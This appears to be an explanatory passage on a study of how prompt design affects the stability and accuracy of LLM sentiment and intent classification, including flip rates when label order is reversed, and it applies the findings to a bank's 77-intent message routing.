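The loss of accuracy seems to come largely from how the program combined the comparisons. It gave an example from class 5 five times the weight of one from class 1. If every comparison were correct, a neutral sentence would gain 15 points against the negative examples and lose 45 against the positive ones. Its total of −30 falls in the range for "negative", so the program would still mislabel it. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues subtracted losses from wins without weighting them, accuracy was only 0.6 points below that of the ordinary prompt, though the flip rate was still 24.5 points higher.

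The most successful method was to show the model one example from each class, ask which was closest in sentiment to the new text, and take a majority vote over five sets of examples. On the three datasets with more than two labels, this lowered the flip rate by 18.1 points and accuracy by only 0.7. Asking the model to place the new text in a ranked list of examples lowered accuracy by 27.6 points and barely changed the flip rate.

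The vote may account for part of the improvement, because five answers are usually steadier than one and the ordinary prompt had only one. Running the ordinary prompt five times with different examples would have been a fairer comparison. The figures also come from a single small model, and all three datasets have ordered labels. The bank's "card lost" category doesn't lie between two others, but the method could still work with one example message for each category. With 77 intents, five sets would mean processing 385 examples to classify each message.

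A prompt chosen for its stability on one model isn't reliably more stable on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues combined the settings that had produced the fewest flipped answers from Qwen3-8B when the labels were reversed. The combined prompt lowered the flip rate from 12.7% to 11.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 9.4% to 8.9% for Granite 4 8B, but raised it from 13.6% to 17.1% for Ministral 3 8B and from 9.8% to 14.6% for Gemma 3 12B.

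If the bank mainly needs to know which answers to distrust, it can run each message twice, with the list in a different order each time, and send the message to an employee if the answers differ. This doesn't require access to probabilities, but it won't catch a message that the model puts in the same wrong queue both times.
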